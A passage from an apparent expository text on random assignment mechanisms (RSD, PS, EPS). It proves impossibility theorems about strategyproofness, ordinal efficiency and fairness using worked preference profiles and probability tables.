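When agents who share a ranking may have ties, RSD is strategyproof, ex post efficient and treats equals equally. A manager may still want ordinal efficiency, because RSD can give agents lotteries that they would all prefer to trade. Sethuraman and Ye's second theorem shows that, with four or more agents, no strategyproof mechanism on this domain is ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. PS has all three properties when agents differ only in their deadlines, so allowing ties higher up the ranking is enough to make the properties incompatible.

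The theorem doesn't follow from the one about envy-freeness because it assumes less fairness, though it also assumes more efficiency and full rather than weak strategyproofness.

### Eight profiles built from three rankings

Take four agents and four slots a, b, c and d. The proof uses only three of the eight admissible rankings:

- strict: a, b, c, d
- early tie: {a b}, c, d
- middle tie: a, {b c}, d

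| Profile | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strict | strict | strict | strict |
| 2 | strict | strict | strict | early tie |
| 3 | strict | strict | early tie | early tie |
| 4 | early tie | strict | early tie | early tie |
| 5 | strict | middle tie | strict | strict |
| 6 | strict | middle tie | strict | early tie |
| 7 | strict | middle tie | early tie | early tie |
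| 8 | early tie | middle tie | early tie | early tie |

Profiles 5 to 8 are the same as profiles 1 to 4, except that agent 2 has the middle tie.

Strategyproofness limits how an agent's chances can change when only that agent's report changes. Suppose an agent switches from the strict ranking to the early tie. Under both reports, a and b are the agent's two best slots, and a, b and c are its three best. If the switch raised the chance of getting a or b, an agent whose true ranking was strict would have a reason to lie. If the switch lowered that chance, an agent whose true ranking had the early tie would have a reason to lie. The chance of getting a or b therefore stays the same. The same argument applies to the chance of getting a, b or c, so the chances of c and of d also stay the same, and only the division between a and b can change. Similarly, a switch between the strict ranking and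 the middle tie leaves the chance of a, the chance of d and the combined chance of b and c unchanged.

Ordinal efficiency then determines how tied objects are divided. An agent with the early tie cannot hold a share of a while someone who strictly prefers a to b holds a share of b, because trading those shares would make the second agent better off and leave the first indifferent. Likewise, an agent with the middle tie cannot hold a share of b while someone who strictly prefers b to c holds a share of c.

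### The first four profiles

In profile 1 all reports are the same, so equal treatment gives every agent each slot with probability 1/4.

In profile 2, agent 4 switches to the early tie. Strategyproofness keeps agent 4's chance of getting a or b at 1/2 and its chances of getting c and d at 1/4 each. If agent 4 held any of a, it would hold less than half of b, and some other agent would hold b and want to trade it for agent 4's share of a. So agent 4 gets none of a and half of b. Equal treatment splits the rest equally among the other three agents.

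| Profile 2 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3, each | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In profile 3, agent 3 switches too. Its chance of a or b was 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 and must stay at 1/2. Equal treatment gives agent 4 the same total, so agents 3 and 4 together hold one unit of a and b. If any of that unit were a, agents 1 and 2 would hold some b and would want to trade. Agents 3 and 4 therefore take all of b, and agents 1 and 2 share a.

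| Profile 3 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In profile 4, agent 1 also switches and keeps a total of 1/2 for a and b. By equal treatment, agents 3 and 4 have the same total, so the three together hold 3/2 units of a and b. There is only one unit of b, so they must hold at least half of a. Agent 2 is now the only agent who isn't indifferent between a and b, and efficiency rules out its holding b while the others hold a. Its lottery is therefore (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). The properties don't determine how the other three divide a and b, but the rest of the proof doesn't depend on that division.

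### Agent 2 becomes indifferent between b and c

Profile 5 differs from profile 1 only in that agent 2 is indifferent between b and c. Agent 2 still gets 1/4 of a, 1/4 of d and a total of 1/2 from b and c. The other three agents all prefer b to c, so efficiency requires agent 2's half to be entirely c. The other three share b equally.

| Profile 5 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 3 and 4, each | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
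| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Profile 6 differs from profile 2 only in agent 2's report and from profile 5 only in agent 4's report, and these comparisons determine the two agents' lotteries. Agent 2 keeps 1/3 of a from profile 2 and a total of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 for b and c, and efficiency again requires this total to be entirely c. Agent 4 keeps 1/6 of c from profile 5 and a total of 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 for a and b, and efficiency requires this total to be entirely b. Agents 1 and 3 share the rest.

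| Profile 6 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 3, each | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Profile 7 also has two such neighbours. From profile 3, agent 2 keeps 1/2 of a and gets 1/4 of c. From profile 6, agent 3 keeps a total of 1/3 + 5/24 = 13/24 of a and b, and 5/24 of c. Equal treatment gives agent 4 the same shares. Agent 1 gets the rest, a total of 2 − 1/2 − 13/12 = 5/12 of a and b, and 1 − 1/4 − 5/12 = 1/3 of c.

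| Profile 7 | a or b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 13/24 | 5/24 | 1/4 |

Agents 3 and 4 together hold 13/12 units of a and b, so they must hold some a. Efficiency then requires that agent 1 get no b, and its full lottery is (5/12, 0, 1/3, 1/4).

In profile 8, agent 2 keeps its 1/2 of a from profile 4 and gets 1/4 of c. Agent 1 keeps its combined 5/12 of a and b and its 1/3 of c from profile 7. Agents 3 and 4 now report the same ranking as agent 1, so they must get the same shares.

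| Profile 8 | a or b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 3 and 4, each | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Required in total | 7/4 | 5/4 | 1 |
| Available | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The shares of c add up to 3 · (1/3) + 1/4 = 5/4, but there is only one unit of c. No table meets all the conditions, so no mechanism has the three properties.

The trouble starts in profile 5, where agent 2 gives up its share of b and so raises the other agents' chances of a or b from 1/2 to 7/12. By strategyproofness, agent 4 keeps this gain in profile 6, where it reports the early tie. But agent 4 also gives up its share of a, and a third of that share goes to agent 2, so agents 1 and 3 get only 13/24 each. Agent 3 in turn keeps its 13/24 in profile 7, and agent 1, the last to switch, has only 5/12. Agents 1, 3 and 4 could have 1/2 each in profile 8 if it stood alone, but agent 1 could then raise its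 chance of a or b in profile 7 from 5/12 to 1/2 by pretending to have the tie.

That last lie might reduce agent 1's chance of getting *a*, so it need not violate weak strategyproofness. The proof therefore depends on full strategyproofness.

For five or more agents, Sethuraman and Ye extend the profiles as in their first theorem. Under efficiency, each added agent gets one of the later slots, and the first four agents face the same eight profiles. The proof uses only the table, so the theorem also holds if agents divide time on the slots instead of drawing lots.

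### Where EPS and RSD leave the proof

EPS, the extension of PS to ties, gives the required lotteries in profiles 1 to 5 but not in profile 6. In profile 6, agents 1, 2 and 3 use up a, taking a third each, while agent 4 builds up a claim to a third of b. Agents 1, 3 and 4 then split the remaining 2/3 of b equally, so agent 4 ends with 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of b. If agent 4 instead hides its tie and reports the strict ranking, the profile becomes profile 5, and it gets a or b with probability 7/12, which is 1/36 more. Its chance of d is 1/4 either way, so the lottery it gets by lying strictly dominates the one it gets by reporting truthfully.

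RSD departs earlier, in profile 3. The first two agents in the random order always get a and b, the third gets c and the fourth gets d. With probability 1/6, agents 3 and 4 come first and one of them has to take a. Agents 1 and 2 are equally likely to come first, and then one of them has to take b. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. If the manager tosses a coin whenever either of agents 3 and 4 could get a, with the other getting b, the lotteries are as follows.

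| Profile 3 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD: agents 1 and 2, each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| RSD: agents 3 and 4, each | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Required: agents 1 and 2, each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Required: agents 3 and 4, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Agents 1 and 2 could each trade 1/12 of b for 1/12 of a without making agents 3 and 4 worse off. The inefficiency appears only when the draws are combined, as with deadlines.

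### Why the theorem needs a fourth agent

With three agents, every ex post efficient table is also ordinally efficient, whatever ties the agents have. Aziz and colleagues proved this in the 2016 version of their paper on indifferences. Before that, it was known only for strict rankings.

The proof uses Katta and Sethuraman's test for ordinal efficiency when rankings have ties. A table is ordinally inefficient exactly when there is a loop of trades in which each agent gives up a share of one object for a share of another that it likes at least as much, and at least one agent strictly gains. Aziz and colleagues first show that any such loop can be shortened until no agent or object appears twice. With three agents, the shortened loop has two or three members.

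Suppose the loop has two agents. Agent 1 holds some b and strictly prefers a, and agent 2 holds some a and likes b at least as much. If the table is ex post efficient, some Pareto efficient assignment gives b to agent 1. Agent 2 cannot have a in that assignment, or the two would swap, so agent 3 has a. Agent 3 must then strictly prefer a to b, because otherwise agents 1 and 3 would swap. Another Pareto efficient assignment gives a to agent 2. Agent 1 cannot have b in it, so agent 3 does. But agent 3 prefers a, and agent 2 would be no worse off with b, so this assignment is not efficient, which is a contradiction. A loop of three leads to a contradiction in a similar way. The argument fails with four agents, because in profile 3 the agent who has a when agent 1 has b need not be the agent who has b when agent 2 has a.

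With three agents, RSD is strategyproof and ordinally efficient, and it treats equals equally, even if any ranking with ties is allowed. Sethuraman and Ye's impossibility theorem therefore needs at least four agents.

### Giving up one requirement

Each of the three requirements is necessary for the theorem, because familiar mechanisms satisfy the other two.

| Requirement given up | Mechanism | What it still offers |
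|---|---|---|
| Strategyproofness | EPS | ordinal efficiency and envy-freeness |
| Ordinal efficiency, but not ex post efficiency | RSD | strategyproofness and equal treatment |
| Efficiency of any kind | equal division | strategyproofness and envy-freeness |
| Equal treatment | serial dictatorship in a fixed order | strategyproofness and ordinal efficiency |

A fixed serial dictatorship works like RSD with ties, but in an order that never changes. In profile 1, the last agent in that order always gets d. In profile 3, equal division gives agents 1 and 2 each a quarter of b, which they would rather exchange for the a that agents 3 and 4 hold.

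For most purposes the choice is between EPS and RSD. Both fall only slightly short in these examples. RSD wastes 1/12 of a trade for each agent in profile 3, and an agent gains 1/36 by lying under EPS in profile 6. But a manager can't tell whether agents have lied under EPS, and if they have, the outcome is efficient and envy-free only according to the false reports. Under RSD, the manager can at least use truthful rankings to calculate the loss.

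Neither of Sethuraman and Ye's two theorems rules out a mechanism on this domain that is ordinally efficient, treats equals equally and is only weakly strategyproof. EPS does not have all three properties.

### A guaranteed equal share instead of equal treatment

Hosseinzadeh Ranjbar and Feizi (2023), in *Random assignments with uniform preferences*, study the same domain with a different fairness condition, the equal division lower bound. It requires every agent's lottery to stochastically dominate an equal chance of each object. They show that no mechanism satisfies this condition and is also strategyproof and ordinally efficient.

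This result differs from Sethuraman and Ye's second theorem only in its fairness condition, which neither implies equal treatment nor follows from it. The lotteries derived above for profile 7 treat equals equally, but agent 1's chance of a or b is 5/12, less than the 1/2 that equal division gives. Conversely, if one of the three agents with the strict ranking in profile 2 gets (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) and the other two get (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), each of these lotteries dominates equal division, but equals are not treated equally. Envy-freeness implies the lower bound, because a lottery that dominates everyone's lottery also dominates their average. RSD also satisfies the bound on this domain, since the k-th agent in the order always gets something at least as good as the k-th slot.

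With four agents, profiles like those above are enough to show the contradiction. In profile 1, the lower bound gives everyone equal chances. In profile 3, it gives each agent at least a 1/2 chance of a or b, and therefore exactly 1/2, since the four agents share only two units. The table is then the same as before. Let x(s, t) be agent s's chance of a when t has the early tie and the other three are strict, and let y(t, s) be agent t's chance of a or b when s has the middle tie and the other three are strict.

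1. An agent t who alone has the early tie gets no a, so for each t the three numbers x(s, t) add up to 1.
2. An agent s who alone has the middle tie gets 1/4 of a and no b, so for each s the three numbers y(t, s) add up to 2 − 1/4 = 7/4.
3. Suppose s has the middle tie, t has the early tie and the other two are strict, as in profile 6. By strategyproofness, s gets x(s, t) of a and t gets y(t, s) of a and b. If one of the strict agents also switched to the early tie, we would be in a profile like 7, where s has 1/2 of a and the lower bound leaves exactly 1/2 of a and b for each of the others. Strategyproofness therefore gives both strict agents 1/2 before the switch as well. All shares of a and b add up to two, so x(s, t) + y(t, s) = 1.
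4. Adding this equation over the three possible agents t shows that, for each s, the numbers x(s, t) add up to 3 − 7/4 = 5/4. Over all four agents s, the total is 5. But by step 1 the total over all four agents t is 4.

Hosseinzadeh Ranjbar and Feizi also show that their result still holds if either of the other requirements is relaxed. Strategyproofness can be weakened to upper-contour strategyproofness, which requires only that if the same set of objects are an agent's favourites under both the old and the new report, the agent's total chance of getting an object from that set stays the same. Alternatively, ordinal efficiency can be replaced with robust efficiency, a condition introduced in *Robust ex-post Pareto efficiency and fairness in random assignments* (Ramezanian and Feizi, 2022). A table is ex post efficient if at least one lottery over Pareto efficient assignments produces it,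 and robustly efficient if every lottery that produces it draws only Pareto efficient assignments. Ordinal efficiency implies robust efficiency, but not the reverse.

Sethuraman and Ye don't state such relaxations, but their proof already allows both under equal treatment. Each time the proof uses strategyproofness, it compares a set of favourites that the two reports share. Profile 3 is the only place where it needs more than ex post efficiency. Suppose that in this profile agent 3 had some chance of a and agent 1 some chance of b. Agents 2 and 4 each have a 1/4 chance of c and of d, so some lottery that produces this table would sometimes draw the assignment (b, c, a, d), in which agents 1 and 3 should swap. RSD's table in profile 3 fails the robust condition for this reason.

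### When any ranking with ties is allowed

Sethuraman and Ye's theorem also applies to the domain of all weak rankings, because that domain contains the uniform domain with ties. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem for strict rankings, the subject of the next section, implies the same impossibility for all weak rankings. Sethuraman and Ye's version shows that the conflict arises even when no agents disagree about which of two objects is better.

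Researchers studying the full preference domain have mostly asked whether weak strategyproofness is attainable. Katta and Sethuraman (2006), in *A solution to the random assignment problem on the full preference domain*, proved that no weakly strategyproof mechanism on this domain is both ordinally efficient and envy-free. Sethuraman and Ye's first theorem requires only ex post efficiency, but this is equivalent to ordinal efficiency with three agents, so the theorem's real improvement is that it holds on a smaller domain.

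The 2017 theorem of Aziz and colleagues, described in the previous section, rules out weak strategyproofness for every ex post efficient extension of PS to ties, with three or more agents. The proof does not apply to RSD because RSD differs from PS at one of the strict profiles it uses. When agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks a, c, b and agent 3 ranks b, c, a, the proof requires agent 3 to get b with probability at least 5/6. PS gives only 3/4, but RSD gives exactly 5/6. For more than three agents, Aziz and colleagues add agents who each have a different favourite object, which the first three agents like least. Efficiency gives each added agent that favourite, leaving the original profiles for the first three.

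Aziz and colleagues conclude that the manipulability of EPS is not a design flaw, because any other extension of PS to ties would also be manipulable, including extensions that don't use eating or growing claims. They left open whether any mechanism that treats all agents alike can be ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof on this domain. This question concerns only four or more agents, because RSD meets these requirements with three, by the result on ex post efficiency above.

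In the preprint *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl (2014) announced a voting rule with fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness properties that no known rule matched, along with a strong existence result for random assignment. The argument used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so it would have shown that such mechanisms exist without constructing one. Brandl withdrew the preprint five weeks later, on 26 November 2014.

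The voting claim turned out to be false. In this setting, a lottery selects one alternative for everybody, and voters may rank alternatives as tied. In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) proved that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof. A computer search reduced the problem to 94 constraints, covering 47 profiles, that cannot all hold, and a proof checker confirmed the result. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) gave the first proof that a person can easily check.

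The theorem of Brandl and colleagues neither proves nor refutes the withdrawn preprint's claim about assignment. An assignment problem is a special voting problem in which the alternatives are whole assignments and each agent is indifferent among all those that give it the same object. With four objects there are 24 alternatives, and an agent with a strict ranking of the objects sorts them into four groups of six. Voters may rank the 24 in any way, so an impossibility proof for voting can use rankings that no agent in an assignment problem would have. Impossibilities for assignment therefore carry over to voting, but this theorem does not carry over to assignment.

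## Any strict ranking: the impossibility theorems

When all rankings are strict, agents have no ties to hide, but they may disagree about which of two objects is better. In the 2001 article that introduced PS, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, this disagreement is enough to rule out any mechanism that is strategyproof and ordinally efficient and treats equals equally.

### The trade that RSD misses

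RSD is strategyproof and treats equals equally, so by the theorem it must be ordinally inefficient at some profile. Bogomolnaia and Moulin gave an example in which agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, d, c. In every order, the first two agents take a and b, and the last two get c and d. Agent 1 gets a if it comes first, or second behind agent 3 or 4, so the probability is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. It gets b if it comes second behind agent 2, with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. By the same reasoning for the last two places, it gets c with probability 5/12 and d with probability 1/12.

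| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD: agents 1 and 2, each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| RSD: agents 3 and 4, each | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| After trading: agents 1 and 2, each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After trading: agents 3 and 4, each | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Everyone gains if agents 1 and 2 each trade 1/12 of b for 1/12 of a, and 1/12 of d for 1/12 of c, with agents 3 and 4. Each agent's chance of getting its favourite object rises from 5/12 to 1/2, its chance of getting one of its two best stays at 1/2, and its chance of getting one of its three best rises from 11/12 to 1. PS produces this improved table because agents 1 and 2 finish a just when agents 3 and 4 finish b.

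Agents 2 and 4 cannot make this trade after the order is drawn. If agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 second, agent 2 takes b because agent 1 already has a, which agent 2 prefers. If agent 3 chooses first and agent 4 second, agent 4 takes a because agent 3 already has b. Agent 2 gets b and agent 4 gets a in different draws, so they can only trade their probabilities of getting these objects before the draw.

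Such profiles are common. Basteck and Ehlers cite a 2009 result by Manea that RSD is almost never ordinally efficient in markets with many agents and many distinct objects. But in the case Che and Kojima studied, where a market grows by adding copies of the same objects, the inefficiency disappears.

### A proof with eight profiles

The proof in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2020) uses only one consequence of strategyproofness, which is that when an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in its report, its chance of getting every other object must stay the same. Otherwise, as with ties, an agent with one of the two rankings could gain by reporting the other.

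Under ordinal efficiency, if one agent prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the first cannot have a positive probability of getting y while the second has a positive probability of getting x. Otherwise, both would gain by trading some of those probabilities.

Agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d throughout. The table gives the reports of the other two agents and the lotteries that the three properties require. An entry such as "1/4 a" means a 1/4 chance of a, and the table omits chances of zero.

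| Profile | Agent 3 reports | Agent 4 reports | Agents 1 and 2, each | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcd | abcd | 1/4 of each | 1/4 of each | 1/4 of each |
| 2 | abcd | abdc | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/3 c, 1/6 d | same as agents 1 and 2 | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/2 d |
| 3 | abcd | adbc | 1/4 a, 1/3 b, 1/3 c, 1/12 d | same as agents 1 and 2 | 1/4 a, 3/4 d |
| 4 | abdc | abdc | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/2 c | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/2 d | same as agent 3 |
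| 5 | abdc | adbc | 1/4 a, 1/3 b, 5/12 c | 1/4 a, 1/3 b, 1/6 c, 1/4 d | 1/4 a, 3/4 d |
| 6 | bacd | abcd | 1/3 a, 1/6 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | 1/2 b, 1/4 c, 1/4 d | same as agents 1 and 2 |
| 7 | bacd | adbc | 1/3 a, 5/24 b, 1/3 c, 1/8 d | 7/12 b, 1/3 c, 1/12 d | 1/3 a, 2/3 d |
| 8 | badc | adbc | 1/3 a, 5/24 b, 11/24 c | 7/12 b, x c, (5/12 − x) d | 1/3 a, (1/12 − x) c, (7/12 + x) d |

Profile 2 shows the typical step. Agent 4 swaps c and d, so it keeps 1/4 of a and 1/4 of b. If it held any c, the others would hold some d and would want to trade, so its remaining half is all d. By equal treatment, the other three agents split the rest equally. In profile 3, agent 4 moves d above b, and by the same argument its share of b becomes d. Profiles 4 and 6 follow from similar swaps by agent 3.

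In profile 5, agent 3 keeps its shares of a and b from profile 3. Agent 4 keeps its 1/4 of a from profile 4 and still gets no c. Efficiency rules out b for agent 4, so it takes 3/4 of d. If agent 1 or 2 held any of the remaining d, agent 3 could hold no c and would need 5/12 of d, more than the 1/4 left. So agent 3 gets all of that 1/4, and the other 1/6 it needs must be c.

In profile 7, agent 3 gets the same shares of c and d as in profile 3, and agent 4 gets 1/3 of a, as in profile 6. Agent 3 holds some d but prefers b and c to d, so agent 4 cannot hold b or c.

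Swapping c and d in agent 3's ranking turns profile 7 into profile 8, so agent 3 keeps 7/12 of b and no a. Agent 4 still has 1/3 of a, because since profile 6 neither agent has changed anything above a, only the order of less preferred objects. Agents 1 and 2 now have 13/24 each in a and b together. If they held any d, agents 3 and 4 could hold no c, and agents 1 and 2 would have to take half of c each, but each has room for only 11/24. They therefore hold no d and 11/24 of c each. That leaves 1/12 of c, so agent 3 gets at most that much.

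But profiles 5 and 8 differ only in that agent 3 swaps a and b, so agent 3's chance of c should be the same in both. It is 1/6 in profile 5 and at most 1/12 in profile 8, which is a contradiction.

In profile 5, c is agent 3's worst object. If agent 3 pretends to prefer b to a, it loses its 1/4 chance of a, its favourite, but at least halves its risk of c. Agent 4 gets part of agent 3's lost share of a and leaves more of d for agent 3. The lie benefits agent 3 if it mainly wants to avoid c. The resulting assignment does not stochastically dominate the truthful one for agent 3, so weak strategyproofness would allow the lie.

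RSD matches the assignments in the proof until profile 4, where it gives agents 1 and 2 each 1/12 of d and agents 3 and 4 each 1/12 of c. Adding agents with different favourites, as Aziz and colleagues did, extends the theorem to more than four agents.

The impossibility does not hold for three agents, because RSD is then ordinally efficient too. In that case, it is the only mechanism that satisfies ordinal efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment. Basteck and Ehlers (2025) show in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* that ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment do not single out RSD in general.

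### Strategyproofness in three parts

Mennle and Seuken had earlier shown that strategyproofness is equivalent to three simpler conditions. Each concerns an agent who swaps two neighbouring objects in its report, from x, y to y, x.

- Upper invariance: the agent's chances of the objects above the pair do not change.
- Lower invariance: its chances of the objects below the pair do not change.
- Swap monotonicity: either its whole lottery stays the same, or its chance of y rises and its chance of x falls.

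An agent can turn the true ranking into any false one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring objects, each time putting a truly worse object ahead of a better one. Under the three conditions, each swap can only move probability from the better object to the worse one. The lottery from the true ranking therefore dominates the lottery from any false one, so the three conditions together are enough.

PS satisfies upper invariance and swap monotonicity but not lower invariance. Upper invariance holds because agents eat in the order they report, so an agent's report about lower objects has no effect until the higher ones have run out.

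PS violates lower invariance in profile 5. It gives agent 4, who ranks a, d, b, c, the lottery (1/4, 0, 1/12, 2/3) over a, b, c and d. If the agent reports a, b, d, c, it gets (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2). Swapping b and d removes its 1/12 chance of c, although c is last in both reports. By eating b before d, the agent gets a share of b before the others finish it, and can still get half of d afterwards. If c is worth nothing to the agent, it gains from the lie whenever it values b at more than two thirds of what it values d.

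### Which parts cause the conflict

The eight-profile proof uses only the two invariance conditions. It therefore gives Mennle and Seuken's first new theorem, that with four or more agents, no mechanism that treats equals equally is upper invariant, lower invariant and ordinally efficient. The theorem covers even mechanisms that sometimes lower an agent's chance of an object when the agent ranks it higher.

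Chun and Yun (2020) prove the same result in a different form in *Upper-contour strategy-proofness in the probabilistic assignment problem*. Their condition, upper-contour strategyproofness from the previous section, requires that if two reports by an agent put the same set of objects at the top, the agent's total chance of getting an object from that set is the same under both. They show that this condition is equivalent to upper and lower invariance together.

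The condition is much weaker than strategyproofness. With four objects, it requires 13 comparisons for each true ranking, while strategyproofness requires 69. Chun and Yun give an example with three objects that meets their condition but violates swap monotonicity. In it, an agent who ranks c first has a 1/4 chance of getting b when it ranks b last and no chance of getting b when it ranks b second.

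Their proof also needs only the four rankings abcd, bacd, bcad and bcda. These are single-peaked, which means that the objects lie on a line and, on either side of its favourite, each agent likes objects less the further away they are. The impossibility therefore holds even when all agents agree on where the objects lie, although all three properties are compatible on some other restricted domains.

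PS shows that giving up lower invariance removes the conflict. Could a mechanism keep lower invariance and give up upper invariance instead? Mennle and Seuken's second theorem rules out a mechanism of this kind that is otherwise as well behaved as PS. With four or more agents, no mechanism is swap monotonic, lower invariant and ordinally efficient and also satisfies three further conditions:

- Anonymity: if two agents exchange reports, they exchange lotteries.
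- Neutrality: renaming the objects only renames them in the outcome.
- Non-bossiness: an agent cannot change anyone else's lottery without changing its own.

The proof starts from the profile in which RSD misses a trade. Anonymity, neutrality and efficiency require the improved table there, in which agents 3 and 4 get no a. By swap monotonicity and non-bossiness, the assignment stays the same when these agents move a to last place. Further steps of this kind lead to a profile in which agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, agent 3 ranks b, a, c, d, and agent 4 ranks d first. The conditions give agent 3 exactly 1/4 of c. If agent 3 swaps a and b, lower invariance keeps its share of c at 1/4. But agents 1 to 3 then have the same ranking, and efficiency gives d to agent 4, so the other three must each get 1/3 of c, which is a contradiction.

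Chun and Yun prove a similar impossibility with fewer conditions but a slightly stronger fairness requirement. With four or more agents, no mechanism satisfies lower invariance, ordinal efficiency and strong equal treatment of equals, which requires that two agents whose rankings agree down to some object have the same chance of getting each object down to that one. They leave open whether lower invariance and ordinal efficiency are compatible with ordinary equal treatment without requiring upper invariance. The known results suggest that lower invariance is the main obstacle.

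### Other fairness conditions

Equal treatment applies only when two agents report exactly the same ranking, which may seldom happen when there are many objects. Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, replaced it with conditions that apply at every profile. He proved that strategyproofness is incompatible with

1. ex post efficiency and envy-freeness, with three or more agents;
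2. ordinal efficiency and weak envy-freeness, with four or more agents;
3. ordinal efficiency and the equal division lower bound, with four or more agents.

Weak envy-freeness requires that no agent's lottery is strictly dominated by another's under the first agent's ranking. It neither implies equal treatment nor follows from it. Suppose three agents all rank a, b, c and get the lotteries (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). No lottery dominates another, so the assignment is weakly envy-free, but it violates equal treatment because agents with the same ranking get different lotteries. If the second agent ranked b first instead, the third agent's lottery would dominate the second's under that new ranking. Nesterov points out that the second agent could then prove unfair treatment, perhaps even in court, using only the reported rankings and the lotteries. An agent with ordinary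 envy would have to appeal to private utilities.

| Fairness condition | Strategyproof and ex post efficient | Strategyproof and ordinally efficient, four or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | impossible with three or more agents | impossible |
| Weak envy-freeness | RSD | impossible |
| Equal division lower bound | RSD | impossible |
| Equal treatment of equals | RSD | impossible |

The proof of the first incompatibility needs only two profiles and gives the same fractions as Sethuraman and Ye's proof with ties. In one profile, agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks b, a, c. As in that proof, efficiency means that agent 3 gets no a and agent 2 gets no b, and envy-freeness determines the remaining probabilities. Agents 1 and 3 each get c, their worst object, with probability 1/4.

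If agent 3 reports a, b, c instead, its chance of c falls to 1/6, so the mechanism is not strategyproof. Unlike the lie about a tie, this lie reduces agent 3's chance of b, its favourite.

The only part of strategyproofness the argument uses is lower invariance. It also replaces envy-freeness with the weaker condition that two agents must have equal chances of an object if both rank the same set of objects above it, even if in different orders. RSD meets strong equal treatment but fails this condition. At the first profile, it gives c to agent 1 with probability 1/3 and to agent 3 with probability 1/6, although both rank it below a and b.

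The equal division lower bound leads to a contradiction quickly because it fixes many assignment probabilities exactly. Everyone ranks a first in the profiles below, so each agent gets 1/4 of it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 initially rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank a, c, b, d. Everyone also ranks d last, so each agent gets 1/4 of d, and efficiency gives agents 1 and 2 half of b each and agents 3 and 4 half of c each. If agents 1 and 2 then swap c and d in their rankings, they keep their halves of b. The bound allows agents 3 and 4 at most 1/4 of d each, so the assignment doesn't change. The profile after the swap is the first row below, and agents 1 and 2 keep the ranking a, b, d, c in the other rows.

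| Agent 3 reports | Agent 4 reports | Agents 1 and 2, each | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acbd | acbd | 1/4 a, 1/2 b, 1/4 d | 1/4 a, 1/2 c, 1/4 d | same as agent 3 |
| abcd | abcd | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/2 d | 1/4 a, 1/4 b, 1/2 c | same as agent 3 |
| abcd | acbd | 1/4 a, 3/8 b, 3/8 d | 1/4 of each | 1/4 a, 3/4 c |

In the second row, a and b are everyone's two best objects, so each agent gets exactly 1/4 of b, and efficiency determines how c and d are divided. In the third row, agent 3 keeps its 1/4 of d from the first row, and agent 4 still gets no d, as in the second. The other agents prefer b to c, so agent 4 gets only c apart from its 1/4 of a. Agent 3 holds some d, so agents 1 and 2 hold no c. Agent 3 therefore gets 1/4 of c and 1/4 of b. The table splits the rest equally between agents 1 and 2, but the proof does not depend on this.

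Finally, agent 3 also reports a, b, d, c, and its share of b stays at 1/4. Any of the first three agents could have been the last to switch, so each of them has 1/4 of b, and the remaining 1/4 goes to agent 4. Agent 4 then has at most half of c, so the others hold some c, which they rank last. They would trade it for agent 4's b, and agent 4 prefers c to b, so the assignment is not ordinally efficient.

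This theorem limits how far a strategyproof mechanism could improve on RSD. RSD satisfies the equal division lower bound, and so would any mechanism that dominates it. With four or more agents, a mechanism that dominates RSD and makes every trade of the kind in the first example therefore gives some agent a reason to lie. Nesterov's result does not rule out a strategyproof mechanism that makes only some of these trades.

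### What envy-free mechanisms cannot promise

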